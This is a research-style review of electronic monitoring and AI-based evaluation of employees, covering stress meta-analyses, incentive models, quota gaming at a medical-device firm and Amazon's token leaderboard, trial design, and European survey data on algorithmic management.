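Monitoring does little to improve performance on average. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources.

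These effects are small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 59% of the monitored employees are more stressed than the average unmonitored colleague, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Across thousands of people this still matters, particularly if monitoring does not improve performance.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found a larger correlation between monitoring and stress, 0.19, across 21 samples. The correlation was similar whether monitoring targeted the task or the person, and whether or not it was continuous. The paper is a conference version, and its performance results differ from those the team later published, so its findings on stress and attitudes are safer to use.

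In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, workers felt less autonomy when monitoring was more invasive (a correlation of −0.22). They count monitoring as more invasive if it tracks more things, singles out individuals or gives workers less control over it. By that definition, a weekly summary of one person's email, chat, calendar and meetings is very invasive. Workers had better attitudes when employers told them more about the monitoring or gave them more control over it (a correlation of 0.24 for each).

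Vendors often say that monitoring is harmless, or even welcome, if employers use it for coaching and not for control. Some evidence supports this. Carroll (2006) analysed studies of monitoring used to give feedback and found that it was associated with better performance. In call centres, *The Invisible Eye?* found better call quality among employees who were assessed more often. In Ravid and colleagues' data, people had worse attitudes when employers monitored them to appraise performance, while attitudes tended to be positive when the monitoring was for development. But the finding on development came from only three samples and could have been due to chance.

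The evidence on stress is less encouraging. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 when it didn't. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. These figures compare different studies, so other differences between the workplaces could explain the gap. Feedback can also be just a number on a screen, which may not feel like coaching. But none of the studies of developmental monitoring in Ravid and colleagues' analysis measured stress, so vendors have little evidence for promising stress-free coaching.

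Performance targets also seem to make monitoring less pleasant. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 with targets and −0.08 without them, though the intervals around the two estimates overlap. The insurer's monthly score comes with feedback and, for claims handlers, a target.

### Why output rose in one study and effort fell in another

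The two writing experiments conflict less than they appear to. In both, people spent less time on each piece when a model was the evaluator, by about 10% for captions and 7% for paid fundraising messages. Almog and colleagues emphasise length as a measure of output, while Abel and colleagues emphasise time as a measure of effort. Someone who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot scores high on length and low on time.

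The task also matters. A longer caption can describe more of the photograph, so writing more is an obvious way to look thorough. A counter on the screen also showed workers how much they had written. A fundraising message has to move the reader, and more detail may not help. A claims letter must both cover every item of damage and calm a customer whose kitchen has flooded.

The studies also had different pay rules. Caption writers could win $1 up to 20 times, and they earned an average bonus of $6 on top of $8 for taking part. Most fundraising writers could win at most $1. Larger bonuses give people more reason to produce whatever they think the evaluator rewards. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because performance pay in the fundraising study raised effort without closing the gap between AI and human evaluation.

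Workers' beliefs about what the evaluator notices probably matter most. Suppose an extra minute of polishing raises a caption's chance of winning $1 from 30% to 40%, which makes the minute worth ten cents. A writer who thinks the evaluator will miss half of such improvements values the minute at five cents, and may prefer to add another sentence or move on.

People's beliefs about an evaluator can be wrong. Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept captions short for the graduate student because they thought a person would prefer concise writing, but the students rewarded length more than GPT-4o did. In the Minecraft study, workers may have believed the AI was impartial, which would explain why low ratings bothered them less.

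Staff at the insurer know that they have a score but not how the model calculates it, so they will guess. Many will guess correctly that closed claims and fast replies count. An assessor should expect both to rise and should check whether anything the score doesn't measure has got worse, such as the tone of difficult phone calls. These changes can happen without anybody deliberately gaming the score.

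### How far this applies to offices

Apart from short follow-ups, the experiments lasted between about ten minutes and a little over an hour. Participants did not know their evaluators and had no promotion, reputation or colleagues to think about. Such limits are common in this kind of research. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on generative AI and work, found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. It also found smaller productivity gains from using AI in the field (15% to 30%) than in controlled trials (20% to 60%). Reactions to AI evaluation could likewise be weaker in real workplaces.

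These effects could also grow over time. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies but a correlation of 0.16 in field studies, perhaps because stress takes time to build up. However, only three of the field studies were experiments, so the difference may also arise because employers with stressful workplaces are more likely to monitor.

The models are also dated. The caption study used GPT-4o and the fundraising study used GPT-4, and current models judge text better. This matters less because participants did the main task before seeing any grade, so they were reacting to what they believed about AI. Those beliefs have probably shifted, but familiarity may not be enough to change behaviour. In Abel and colleagues' study, people who used AI several times a week thought more highly of it as an evaluator but didn't maintain their effort any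 better.

### A field trial an employer could run

An employer can measure the effect on its own staff by giving the scores and summaries to randomly chosen teams and comparing them with the rest, ideally before launch. The insurer has already launched the functions, so it would have to switch them off for 20 of its 40 teams. People who have learned to write for the score may keep doing so for a while, which would make the trial understate the effect.

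The firm should randomise whole teams, because colleagues talk and one manager can't easily run two systems side by side. It should balance the groups by job, so that the claims teams don't all end up in one group. It should tell everyone truthfully who or what is evaluating them, because the trial is meant to measure how that knowledge changes their behaviour. A six-month trial would cover a full review period and give the novelty time to wear off.

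| Outcome | How to measure it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Experienced colleagues grade a random sample of files without knowing the author or group | More output but worse work |
| Quantity and time | Claims closed, length of letters, hours worked | Faster work, or longer text for its own sake |
| Later problems | Complaints and reopened claims within 90 days | Mistakes that looked like speed |
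| Unscored work | Colleagues report who trained or helped them | Less help for others |
| Pay | The manager's independent grade and the final grade, in both groups | Lower pay that nobody protests about |
| Stress and autonomy | A short confidential survey before, during and after | Harm that output figures miss |

The insurer should choose one main outcome in advance, and blind-graded quality is the best candidate. Testing six outcomes at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the outcomes are unrelated. The insurer should compare quality between the groups without adjusting for length or quantity, because the score may have changed those too. Grading three files for each of 360 people would take 360 hours at 20 minutes a file.

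If the model's score doesn't affect pay during a trial, the trial won't show how people behave when it does. But it is hard to justify cutting someone's bonus for an experiment. One compromise is to pay each person according to the higher of the model's grade and the manager's independent grade. The model's grade can then raise someone's pay but not lower it, so the trial may still miss some of the effect of fear of a low score.

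The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *d* be the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% threshold, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*².

| Effect size (*d*) | Comparable result | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Loss of writing time among all paid writers in Abel and colleagues | about 820 |
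| 0.25 | Loss among the less committed paid writers in the same study | about 260 |
| 0.28 | Extra caption length in Almog and colleagues | about 200 |
| 0.50 | A much larger effect than either | about 64 |

The insurer has 180 people per group, but they aren't independent of each other, because people in one team share a manager and a workload. If 5% of the variation in quality lies between teams, the 180 count as about 129 independent people (180 / (1 + 8 × 0.05)), and the smallest detectable effect rises from about 0.30 to 0.35.

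Measuring the quality of everyone's work before the trial recovers most of the loss. If earlier quality correlates at 0.7 with later quality, adjusting for it lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.25. This doubles the grading, and the insurer would still have too few people to study its less committed staff separately. Several firms could run the same trial and pool their results.

If the insurer found "no significant difference", quality could still have fallen. Even with a measured difference of exactly zero, the true effect could be as large as 0.17 in either direction. The insurer could then rule out a collapse in quality, but not a loss as large as the average loss among Abel and colleagues' paid writers.

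## Setting targets without teaching staff to game them

The claims handler with a score of 61 can reach the target of 75 by working better, by dropping work that the score doesn't count, or by raising the score in a way that helps nobody. A target produces some mixture of these, depending partly on how the employer sets it.

### Why a bonus for one task can damage another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a "multitask" model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In a simple version, a worker chooses how much effort to put into measured work, *x*, such as closing claims, and unmeasured work, *y*, such as training a colleague. The worker picks both to maximise

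*m*(*x* + *y*) + *bx* − ½(*x*² + *y*²) − *kxy*.

The first term is the worker's satisfaction from doing the job, and *m* is its strength. The second is a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured work. The last two are the costs of effort, which grow faster the more the worker does. *k* is how much harder effort on one task makes the other. It is 0 if the tasks don't interfere and close to 1 if they compete for the same hours.

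At the worker's best choice, a little more effort on either task gains exactly as much as it costs:

*m* + *b* = *x* + *ky*

*m* = *y* + *kx*.

The second equation gives *y* = *m* − *kx*. Putting this into the first gives

*x* = *m* / (1 + *k*) + *b* / (1 − *k*²)

*y* = *m* / (1 + *k*) − *kb* / (1 − *k*²).

Without a bonus, the worker puts equal effort into claims and training. A bonus raises the effort on claims, *x*, and, if *k* is above 0, lowers the effort on training, *y*. This happens because an hour spent on claims now pays better, not because the worker has become lazy or dishonest or cares less about training.

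Suppose *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, and the firm values unmeasured work three times as much as measured work.

| Bonus (*b*) | Measured effort (*x*) | Unmeasured effort (*y*) | Value to the firm (*x* + 3*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total value of the work falls by a quarter, even before the firm pays the bonus. But a manager who looks only at the score sees a great success, because measured work triples.

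If the firm values a unit of *y* at *v* times a unit of *x*, each extra unit of bonus changes the total value by (1 − *vk*) / (1 − *k*²). The bonus raises the total only if *v* is below 1/*k*, which is 2 in this example. Bonuses for output work well in jobs where the measured output covers nearly everything that matters, or where the other tasks don't compete for the same time. Training newcomers takes hours that a claims handler could spend on claims, so a bonus for closing claims is risky.

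### A requirement to send 200 queries a month

The model assumes that measured work is at least real. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where much of it was not real. A large medical-device company in China built an AI assistant to search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. It opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production staff on 1 March 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8% had sent it a query.

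The chief executive's office then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, which is nine or ten per working day. Staff who missed the target once faced a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The mandate got people to try the tool. The share of staff who had used it rose 31 percentage points in April, to 46%, and reached 59% by the end of June. The mandate began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large jump in a month. About 70% of the three-month gain came in April, which suggests that a one-month requirement might have achieved most of it. Even with the threat of fines, two in five staff had never sent a query by July.

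Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query, so they could see how people met the target. Among staff who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and only 5% sent more than 220. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few days. Of all queries, 31% were either unrelated to work or word-for-word repeats of a query the same person had already sent that month.

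In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, head office cut the target to 100 in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches took the memo as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, eight switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing 200 at the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare staff at branches that had switched with staff at those that hadn't, in the same month.

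| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (30% of the average) | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about 1% to 15% |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were therefore useless to the firm. Staff still aimed at the target, since 11% of users now sent exactly 100. But 25% exceeded it by more than a tenth, up from 5%, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31% to 18%.

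The average combines opposite changes in work-related queries from two groups. Staff who had previously sent close to 200 queries cut about 20 work-related ones a month, along with 39 repeated or off-task ones. Everyone else sent about 14 more work-related queries. Some of the 20 may have been padding that looked like work, but the firm may also have lost some useful queries.

The 7% rise in sales is the most striking result, but its size is hard to explain. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month. Even at five minutes each, that would save two and a half hours, or roughly 1.5% of a working month. In the same data, a person's sales were only about 0.7% higher in months when they sent 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries. A calmer end to the month may also have helped. The estimate comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, although it holds up when the researchers leave out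 any one branch. The finding that sales rose seems more trustworthy than the estimate of how much.

The study doesn't show that 100 is the best target, or that having a target is better than having none, because no branch removed the requirement.

### Amazon's token leaderboard

Amazon's target was for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in early 2026 it began tracking their use of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Employees built a leaderboard called Kirorank that ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Most public information about it comes from anonymous employees and company statements, so nobody outside Amazon knows how common the gaming was.

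In May the *Financial Times* reported that some employees were having AI agents do pointless tasks to climb the rankings, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff this would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched the figures anyway. "Managers are looking at it," one said, in a quotation that NeuronFeed repeated. Another employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

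The token counts changed people's behaviour even though they had no official link to pay. In the multitask model, *b* is what the worker expects to gain from a higher number, regardless of the written policy.

Amazon shut the leaderboard down on 29 May. It officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. But according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had created extra costs and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was a beta version used by only some employees, and that the company discourages using token counts to measure developers.

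In October, Amazon's engineering leaders sent developers new guidance, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" metrics and warns that they could do harm as targets. If an engineer's work doesn't benefit from AI, Terkowitz describes this as "a finding, not a failing" and says the engineer should document why and tell their manager.

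But the same memo says that the metrics correlate well with the results that matter, and that it is appropriate to use them, with care, in thinking about careers and performance. It says managers should look at the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why people there use it so little, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use comes with more output. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions. The article also reports that Amazon has adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

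Checking heavy users' output is a good idea, because it would expose someone who runs agents with no real task. The argument from correlation is weaker, because good teams may simply use more AI, and a correlation can disappear once people start chasing the number. This is Goodhart's law, which Roytburg quotes as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An engineer who knows that managers examine the lowest tenth of users also has a reason to get out of that group, and could do so by running a few pointless agents.

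A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", which covered about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per person. It closed in April after press reports, according to Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*.

Fixed minimums and rankings encourage different kinds of gaming. Staff at the medical-device company stopped at about 200 queries because further queries earned them nothing. On a leaderboard, people can always move up by using more tokens, so competitive people have no reason to stop, and the employer pays for the computing.

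Some employers openly link AI use to reviews. Gong and colleagues write that firms increasingly include it in performance evaluations. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, told staff in a 2025 memo that using AI was a "baseline expectation" and that the company would add questions about it to performance and peer reviews. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that by September 2026 Lütke was complaining of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that colleagues then have to check. Nobody has shown that the review questions caused this, but a review that measures how much AI someone uses credits them for such an email without counting the time their colleagues spend checking it.

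### When a model reads the work

Token counts and query counts are easy to game because they don't measure content. A language model can read the content, so an employer might hope to use one to count only useful queries, or to reward training as well as closed claims. The gain would be large if the model could measure this work. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.5 on both kinds of effort raises *x* and *y* to 1 each and the total value to 4, compared with 2.67 without a bonus and 2.33 with a bonus on *x* alone.

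Gong and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries, and it agreed well with human readers (a kappa of 0.815 on 1,000 queries). It identified much worthless activity that the company's own counter had included. But the researchers ran the model in May 2026, months after staff had written the queries, so nobody had written them to influence how it would sort them.

Anyone who knew the rules could easily have gamed them. A query counted as work-related even if it was a single term from the employee's daily work, and it counted as repeated only if its wording exactly matched an earlier query. A salesperson could have typed 200 different product names and achieved a perfect record.

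The insurer would face the same difficulty with training, because its model reads only text about the work. A handler can spend an hour teaching a colleague, or two minutes getting the assistant to write a warm account of a session that barely happened. If the bonus depends on the account, it measures the writing and leaves the teaching unmeasured. The longer captions in Almog and colleagues' experiment suggest that people already adjust their writing to what they think a model will favor.

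A subtler target can still be better if the easiest way to raise the score is also something the customer would want. For example, when handlers know that the model checks whether a letter answers every question the customer asked, the easiest way to score well may be to answer the questions.

An employer can test how easily a target can be gamed before launching it. It could ask five volunteers to spend an hour raising the scores of some old files as far as they can without improving the work. Experienced colleagues would then grade both versions blind. If the scores rise by 15 points and the colleagues see no improvement, staff will probably discover the same tricks within a few months.

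Scoring the content also makes gaming harder to detect. When staff game a quota of 200, their totals cluster at 200, but files written to score well with a model look like good work. An employer that switches from counting output to scoring its content may see the obvious signs of gaming disappear and wrongly conclude that the gaming has stopped.

### Choices when setting a measure

Caitlin Collins of Betterworks recommends naming the business outcome first, then the behaviour that leads to it, and only then the daily activity to track (quoted in Human Resources Director, *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value*, 2026). Betterworks sells performance-management software, so it profits when employers track more things, but the order is sensible. A token leaderboard reverses it by starting with the activity.

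The level of a target should reflect what people do without one. Most staff at the medical-device company had never used the assistant, so 200 queries a month was a huge increase, and inventing queries was the quickest way to meet the target. A low minimum with an end date would suit a firm that mainly wants people to try a tool, but if the minimum is too low, people may give up before they learn to use the tool well.

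The insurer's target of 75 is a cut-off, so a 74 fails and a 76 passes even though the work may be identical. Someone at 73 has a strong reason to gain two more points, while someone at 90 has no reason to improve. A sliding scale removes the sudden change at 75, but it gives everyone a small reason to game the score, including people who were safely above the target.

Keeping a formula secret makes it harder to game but also hides its mistakes from staff. Exams are a useful compromise, because students know the syllabus but not the questions. The insurer could publish what good claims work looks like and keep secret only which files an experienced colleague will read. If a handler pads one file in ten, a reader who picks five at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one padded file. With 20 files, the chance is 88%.

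*Rotation* means changing what the firm measures from time to time. Suppose the insurer tosses a coin at the end of each period to decide whether to pay the bonus of 0.5 on the measured work or the normally unmeasured work. The worker expects 0.25 on each, effort on both rises to 0.83, and the total value is 3.33. This is better than no bonus, and the firm has to do the expensive assessment of training only half the time. But rotation works only if it includes the neglected task, so alternating between claims closed and speed of reply would do nothing for training. It also makes periods hard to compare, and staff may reasonably dislike having their pay depend on a coin toss.

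A team measure would credit the claims handler's team with the extra claims her two trainees close. But in a team of nine, each person gets only a ninth of the reward for their own extra effort, so some may coast, and colleagues may put pressure on someone who is slow because of illness. Amazon has a broader measure of this kind, "cost to serve software". According to Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices*, it estimates how much teams benefit from better tools and methods when delivering software to customers. An individual engineer would struggle to change this figure by sending pointless queries.

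The insurer could also use the score only for feedback and stop basing pay on it. This removes the incentive to game the score only if staff believe it has no other use. NeuronFeed reports that Amazon restricted its figures on AI use so that only each employee and their manager could see them. This stops colleagues from competing, but the manager who writes the employee's review still sees the figures. If the insurer wants staff to use a feedback score honestly, it should show the score only to the handler.

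### Signs of gaming in the data

The medical-device company cut its target because staff complained, and head office hadn't looked at what was in the queries. Asking people how they meet a target is still the easiest way to find out whether they game it, provided they can answer without risk. The records can then help confirm the answers.

| Sign | At the medical-device company | At the insurer | A possible innocent explanation |
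|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching at the target | 12% of users sent exactly 200 queries | Many scores of 75 to 79, few of 70 to 74 | People worked harder to reach a goal |
| A rush before the deadline | 7% to 8% of queries on each of the last days, up from 3% | Many claims closed in the last two days of the month | Accounting or customer deadlines |
| Repetition | Word-for-word repeats of earlier queries | Nearly identical letters and file notes | Standard wording that serves customers well |
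| Behaviour that follows the target | The spike moved from 200 to 100 | Scores bunch around a new target soon after it changes | Staff followed a new instruction |
| A number that rises without the outcome | More queries under the higher target, but lower sales | More closed claims, but more reopened ones | A storm brought in difficult claims |

None of these signs proves gaming. Suppose that before the insurer set its target, 20 of the 160 claims handlers scored 70 to 74 and another 20 scored 75 to 79. Afterwards, eight score in the lower band and 32 in the upper. The target has probably moved about 12 people from below 75 to above it, but they may have improved their scores by working better. To find out, the firm can have colleagues grade files from before and after the change without knowing which are which. If quality held up, the target worked as intended for those files, though the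 firm should still check whether the same people have stopped helping colleagues.

The insurer should also wait 90 days, as in the field trial, before deciding whether a rise in the score was real, because reopened claims take weeks to appear.

Looking for gaming can also increase surveillance. Gong and colleagues read every query that staff had sent, which made their study possible, but an employer that did this routinely would also read questions about illnesses, grievances and union business. An employer can first look for bunching and deadline rushes in counts and dates without names, and check the complaints and reopened claims already in its records. If these suggest a problem, it can read a small sample of work files with the names removed, without reading private prompts.

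An employer that finds widespread gaming should usually change the target before disciplining anyone. When a third of a company's queries are worthless, the most likely cause is the requirement to send them. Punishing the people who got caught would mostly teach the others to vary their wording.

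## Comparing office workers' experience with platform and warehouse work

The medical-device company and Amazon are individual cases that became known partly because their targets went wrong. Surveys give a better idea of how many people work under software that monitors, directs or evaluates them. None of the surveys below separates language models from older tools such as time clocks and scheduling programs, so they are mainly useful for showing how closely offices already resembled platforms and warehouses in about 2024, before many employers had language model assistants.

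### Why the figures run from 7% to 90%

The largest worker survey is the European Commission's AIM-WORK, conducted by telephone in all 27 EU countries. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports its results. On the employers' side, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of mid-level managers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) covers people who do remote work through online platforms, such as freelance developers and teachers. The table compares these studies' results on monitoring with those of four other surveys from Eurofound's literature review.

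| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | 70,316 people in the EU | "Does your employer monitor your calls or emails?" | 12% |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | 36,644 workers in 34 European countries | To what extent "a computer programme" monitors their performance | 18% in the EU, to a large or some extent |
| OSH Pulse, 2025 | 28,220 workers in 30 European countries | Whether "the organisation where you work" uses digital technologies to monitor work and behaviour | 25% in the EU |
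| Eurobarometer 554, 2024 | 26,415 EU residents | Whether digital technologies, "including AI", monitored workers in a current or previous workplace | 24%, often or all the time |
| ESENER, 2024 | Over 41,000 workplaces in 30 European countries | Whether machines or computers monitor workers' performance or behaviour | 7% |
| OECD, 2024 | 6,047 managers in six countries | Whether the firm provides software for any of seven kinds of monitoring | 67% in four EU countries, 90% in the US, 32% in Japan |
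| Eurofound's platform survey | Almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 EU countries | Whether the platform monitors their communications | 67% |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from counting firms instead of people. Suppose eight of ten equally large firms each use software to plan shifts for a quarter of their staff. Then 80% of firms have adopted algorithmic management, but only 20% of workers experience it. The OECD also counts a firm as an adopter if it provides any one of 15 tools, and acknowledges that its totals are high (79% of firms in the four EU countries) because this definition is broad. ESENER asked narrower questions and included more small workplaces.

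The wording of the survey questions also affects the answers. Someone can answer yes to OSH Pulse because of software that the employer uses only on other staff. The Eurobarometer question includes previous jobs, and its mention of AI may change what people think of. Workers can also report only the monitoring they know about. In AIM-WORK, only about half of the people who reported monitoring said their employer had told them about it, so others may be monitored without knowing it.

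A single survey can produce very different figures depending on whether it counts workers who face any monitoring or every type. In AIM-WORK, about 60% of workers face at least one form of digital monitoring or algorithmic management, while 2% face every type. The best-known US figure also counts workers who have experienced any monitoring. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reports that more than two-thirds of workers in a national survey had experienced some electronic monitoring, according to LPE Project's *Your Boss Is Probably Spying on You*. AIM-WORK and the OECD's employer survey don't cover the United Kingdom, so they provide no evidence about the insurer's UK staff.

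Sponsors mostly affect which results get attention. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, calls the OECD's adoption rates "alarming" in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) and highlights that 55% of US firms monitor the content of conversations. The OECD's own brief on the same survey calls it "encouraging" that nearly 90% of managers report some safeguard, such as guidelines or staff consultation. The union federation UNI Europa headlined its *Algorithmic Management* survey of about 1,400 workers with the one in three "left in the dark". The think tank Center for Data Innovation (2025) complained that a US government report on workplace surveillance was one-sided. The government report relied on comments from people who chose to write in, so it can't show how common anything is.

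Reports can also apply figures to workers outside the original sample. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) opens with Eurofound's results for online platform workers as evidence about "working life across Europe". If a works council used the 67% for monitored communications in a leaflet about office staff, it would be quoting a figure more than five times AIM-WORK's 12%.

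### Monitoring, direction and evaluation in offices

Employers in every kind of work track time. In AIM-WORK, 37% of EU workers said their employer automatically monitors their hours. Office monitoring covers more of what people do on a computer. Across all jobs, 14% reported monitoring of their internet use and 11% of their keystrokes, screen or documents. In banking, 31% reported monitoring of calls or emails, compared with 5% of lorry drivers. But 60% of the drivers had a tracker in their vehicle. Both groups are monitored fairly closely, but their employers record different things.

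Software also directs work, automatically setting the hours of 24% of EU workers and allocating the tasks of 21%. This is less common among professionals and managers than among machine operators. However, the European Working Conditions Survey found that automatic task allocation was more common in financial services (34%) than in transport (25%). A queue that assigns each claims handler the next file would count as automatic allocation, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that bank staff work like drivers.

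Automated evaluation is rarer. In AIM-WORK, 12% of respondents said that software ranks them on a leaderboard or dashboard, and 13% said that it awards them points, prizes or stars. In Germany, where most of the insurer's staff work, the figures were 11% and 12%. Clerical workers experienced the most automated evaluation of any occupational group.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues then looked at combinations of monitoring and automated management. About 7% of EU workers experience a "physical" type, common in transport and logistics, in which software tracks their location and directs their work. Another 9% experience an "informational" type, most common in finance and insurance, which combines monitoring of computer activity with automated evaluation. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), a summary by three of the researchers, reports that the physical type is associated with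 more stress and less autonomy, but that the informational type has no significant negative consequences.

This is the best evidence against the idea that office workers experience monitoring just as warehouse workers do, and it deserves serious consideration, but it may not apply to a system like the insurer's. AIM-WORK asked about leaderboards and points, which are milder than a drafted grade that sets someone's bonus. The comparison group also includes people who don't know they are monitored, which would hide some of the harm.

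AIM-WORK's questions about AI covered only tools that workers use themselves. In the previous year, 30% of respondents had used one for work, most commonly ChatGPT, and most users said it made their work easier. These findings don't show that workers want their employers to evaluate them with AI.

### Professionals who work through platforms

Eurofound's platform survey is a strong reason to doubt the common assumption that algorithmic management suits only simple, repetitive jobs. Of the online platform workers who took part, 78% reported time tracking and 53% reported screen monitoring, through screenshots or logged keystrokes. Between 64% and 70%, depending on the group, had a leaderboard.

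Eurofound classes 43% of them as working under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy monitoring, rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Among software developers and technology consultants, the share is more than half. Only 10% of developers work under "low control", which is closest to traditional freelancing.

Developers employed by an ordinary firm do similar work, so the difficulty of the work can't be what protects them. Eurofound suggests that platforms "unbundle" professional services into specific tasks that software can manage. An employer could do the same. The insurer might turn an underwriter's week into a list of risks, each with a time limit and a grade, and a language model could help compile the list from files and calendars.

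### What professionals say about it

Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose employer timed her appointments, faced both surveillance and pressure over her metrics. She told ABC News that she felt "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless". She went on medical leave and tried to organise a union, and says she lost her job after the leave.

Arianna Anaya, who taught a college writing class, discovered that an administrator was reading papers her students had uploaded. She describes surveillance without a numerical target, but the Amazon employees who ran pointless AI tasks were under pressure to meet one. Neither case involves a language model judging someone's work.

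Call-centre work is office work that closely resembles warehouse work. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, takes its title from a Reddit post about warehouses, deliveries and call centres. According to the post, employers discipline people who are slower than average, so everyone cuts corners on quality and safety, and the average gets faster. Some staff are always below average, so employers who follow this rule will always have people to discipline.

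Other workers report benefits from AI. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite an earlier OECD survey of 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. On measures that included fairness in management, workers who used AI were about four times as likely to say it had improved their working conditions as to say it had worsened them. However, the survey predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the AI users it asked may have had little experience of AI judging them.

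In the OECD's employer survey, 60% of managers who use algorithmic tools said the tools improved their decisions, but 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% couldn't follow the software's logic. US managers commonly believed the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. According to Eurofound's literature review, CEC European Managers, which represents managers, has called for a "right to a human manager" and named Copilot among the tools that automate monitoring.

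Workers' reactions also depend on how employers use these tools. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told ABC News that many employers use them openly and let employee boards review them, while others secretly rank and score their staff.

### The five features side by side

In the table, "documented" means a survey, a detailed study or a company's own policy shows the feature in that kind of work. It doesn't mean that everyone experiences it. "Partly documented" means the evidence covers only part of the feature or mixes office jobs with others.

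| Feature | Office employees | Platform workers | Warehouse workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous measurement of individuals | Documented: 31% in EU banking report monitoring of calls or emails | Documented: 78% of online platform workers report time tracking | Documented: Amazon's scanners time each item |
| Numerical targets | Partly documented: 12% of all EU workers are on a leaderboard, which may carry no target | Documented: Uber sets a minimum rating | Documented: items per hour at Amazon |
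| Consequences tied to the numbers | Partly documented: 14% of firms in the OECD survey use software to sanction poor performance, in any kind of job | Documented: 20–27% of online platform workers face immediate suspension or termination | Documented: warnings and dismissal at Amazon, but not how often |
| Opacity | Partly documented: about half of monitored EU workers say their employer told them | Documented: Human Rights Watch found opaque rules at six of seven US platforms | Partly documented: some Amazon staff learned of the tracking by accident |
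| No effective appeal | Unknown | Partly documented: Uber has an appeal process but gives no success rate | Partly documented: an Amazon manager can clear idle time, but may not |

The evidence in the warehouse column relies heavily on one company and on workers who used online forums. The evidence in the office column would be even weaker if it covered only language model assistants. Microsoft's documentation shows that an assistant can keep detailed records on named people, but none of these surveys measures how many employees have a model-written score that affects their pay.

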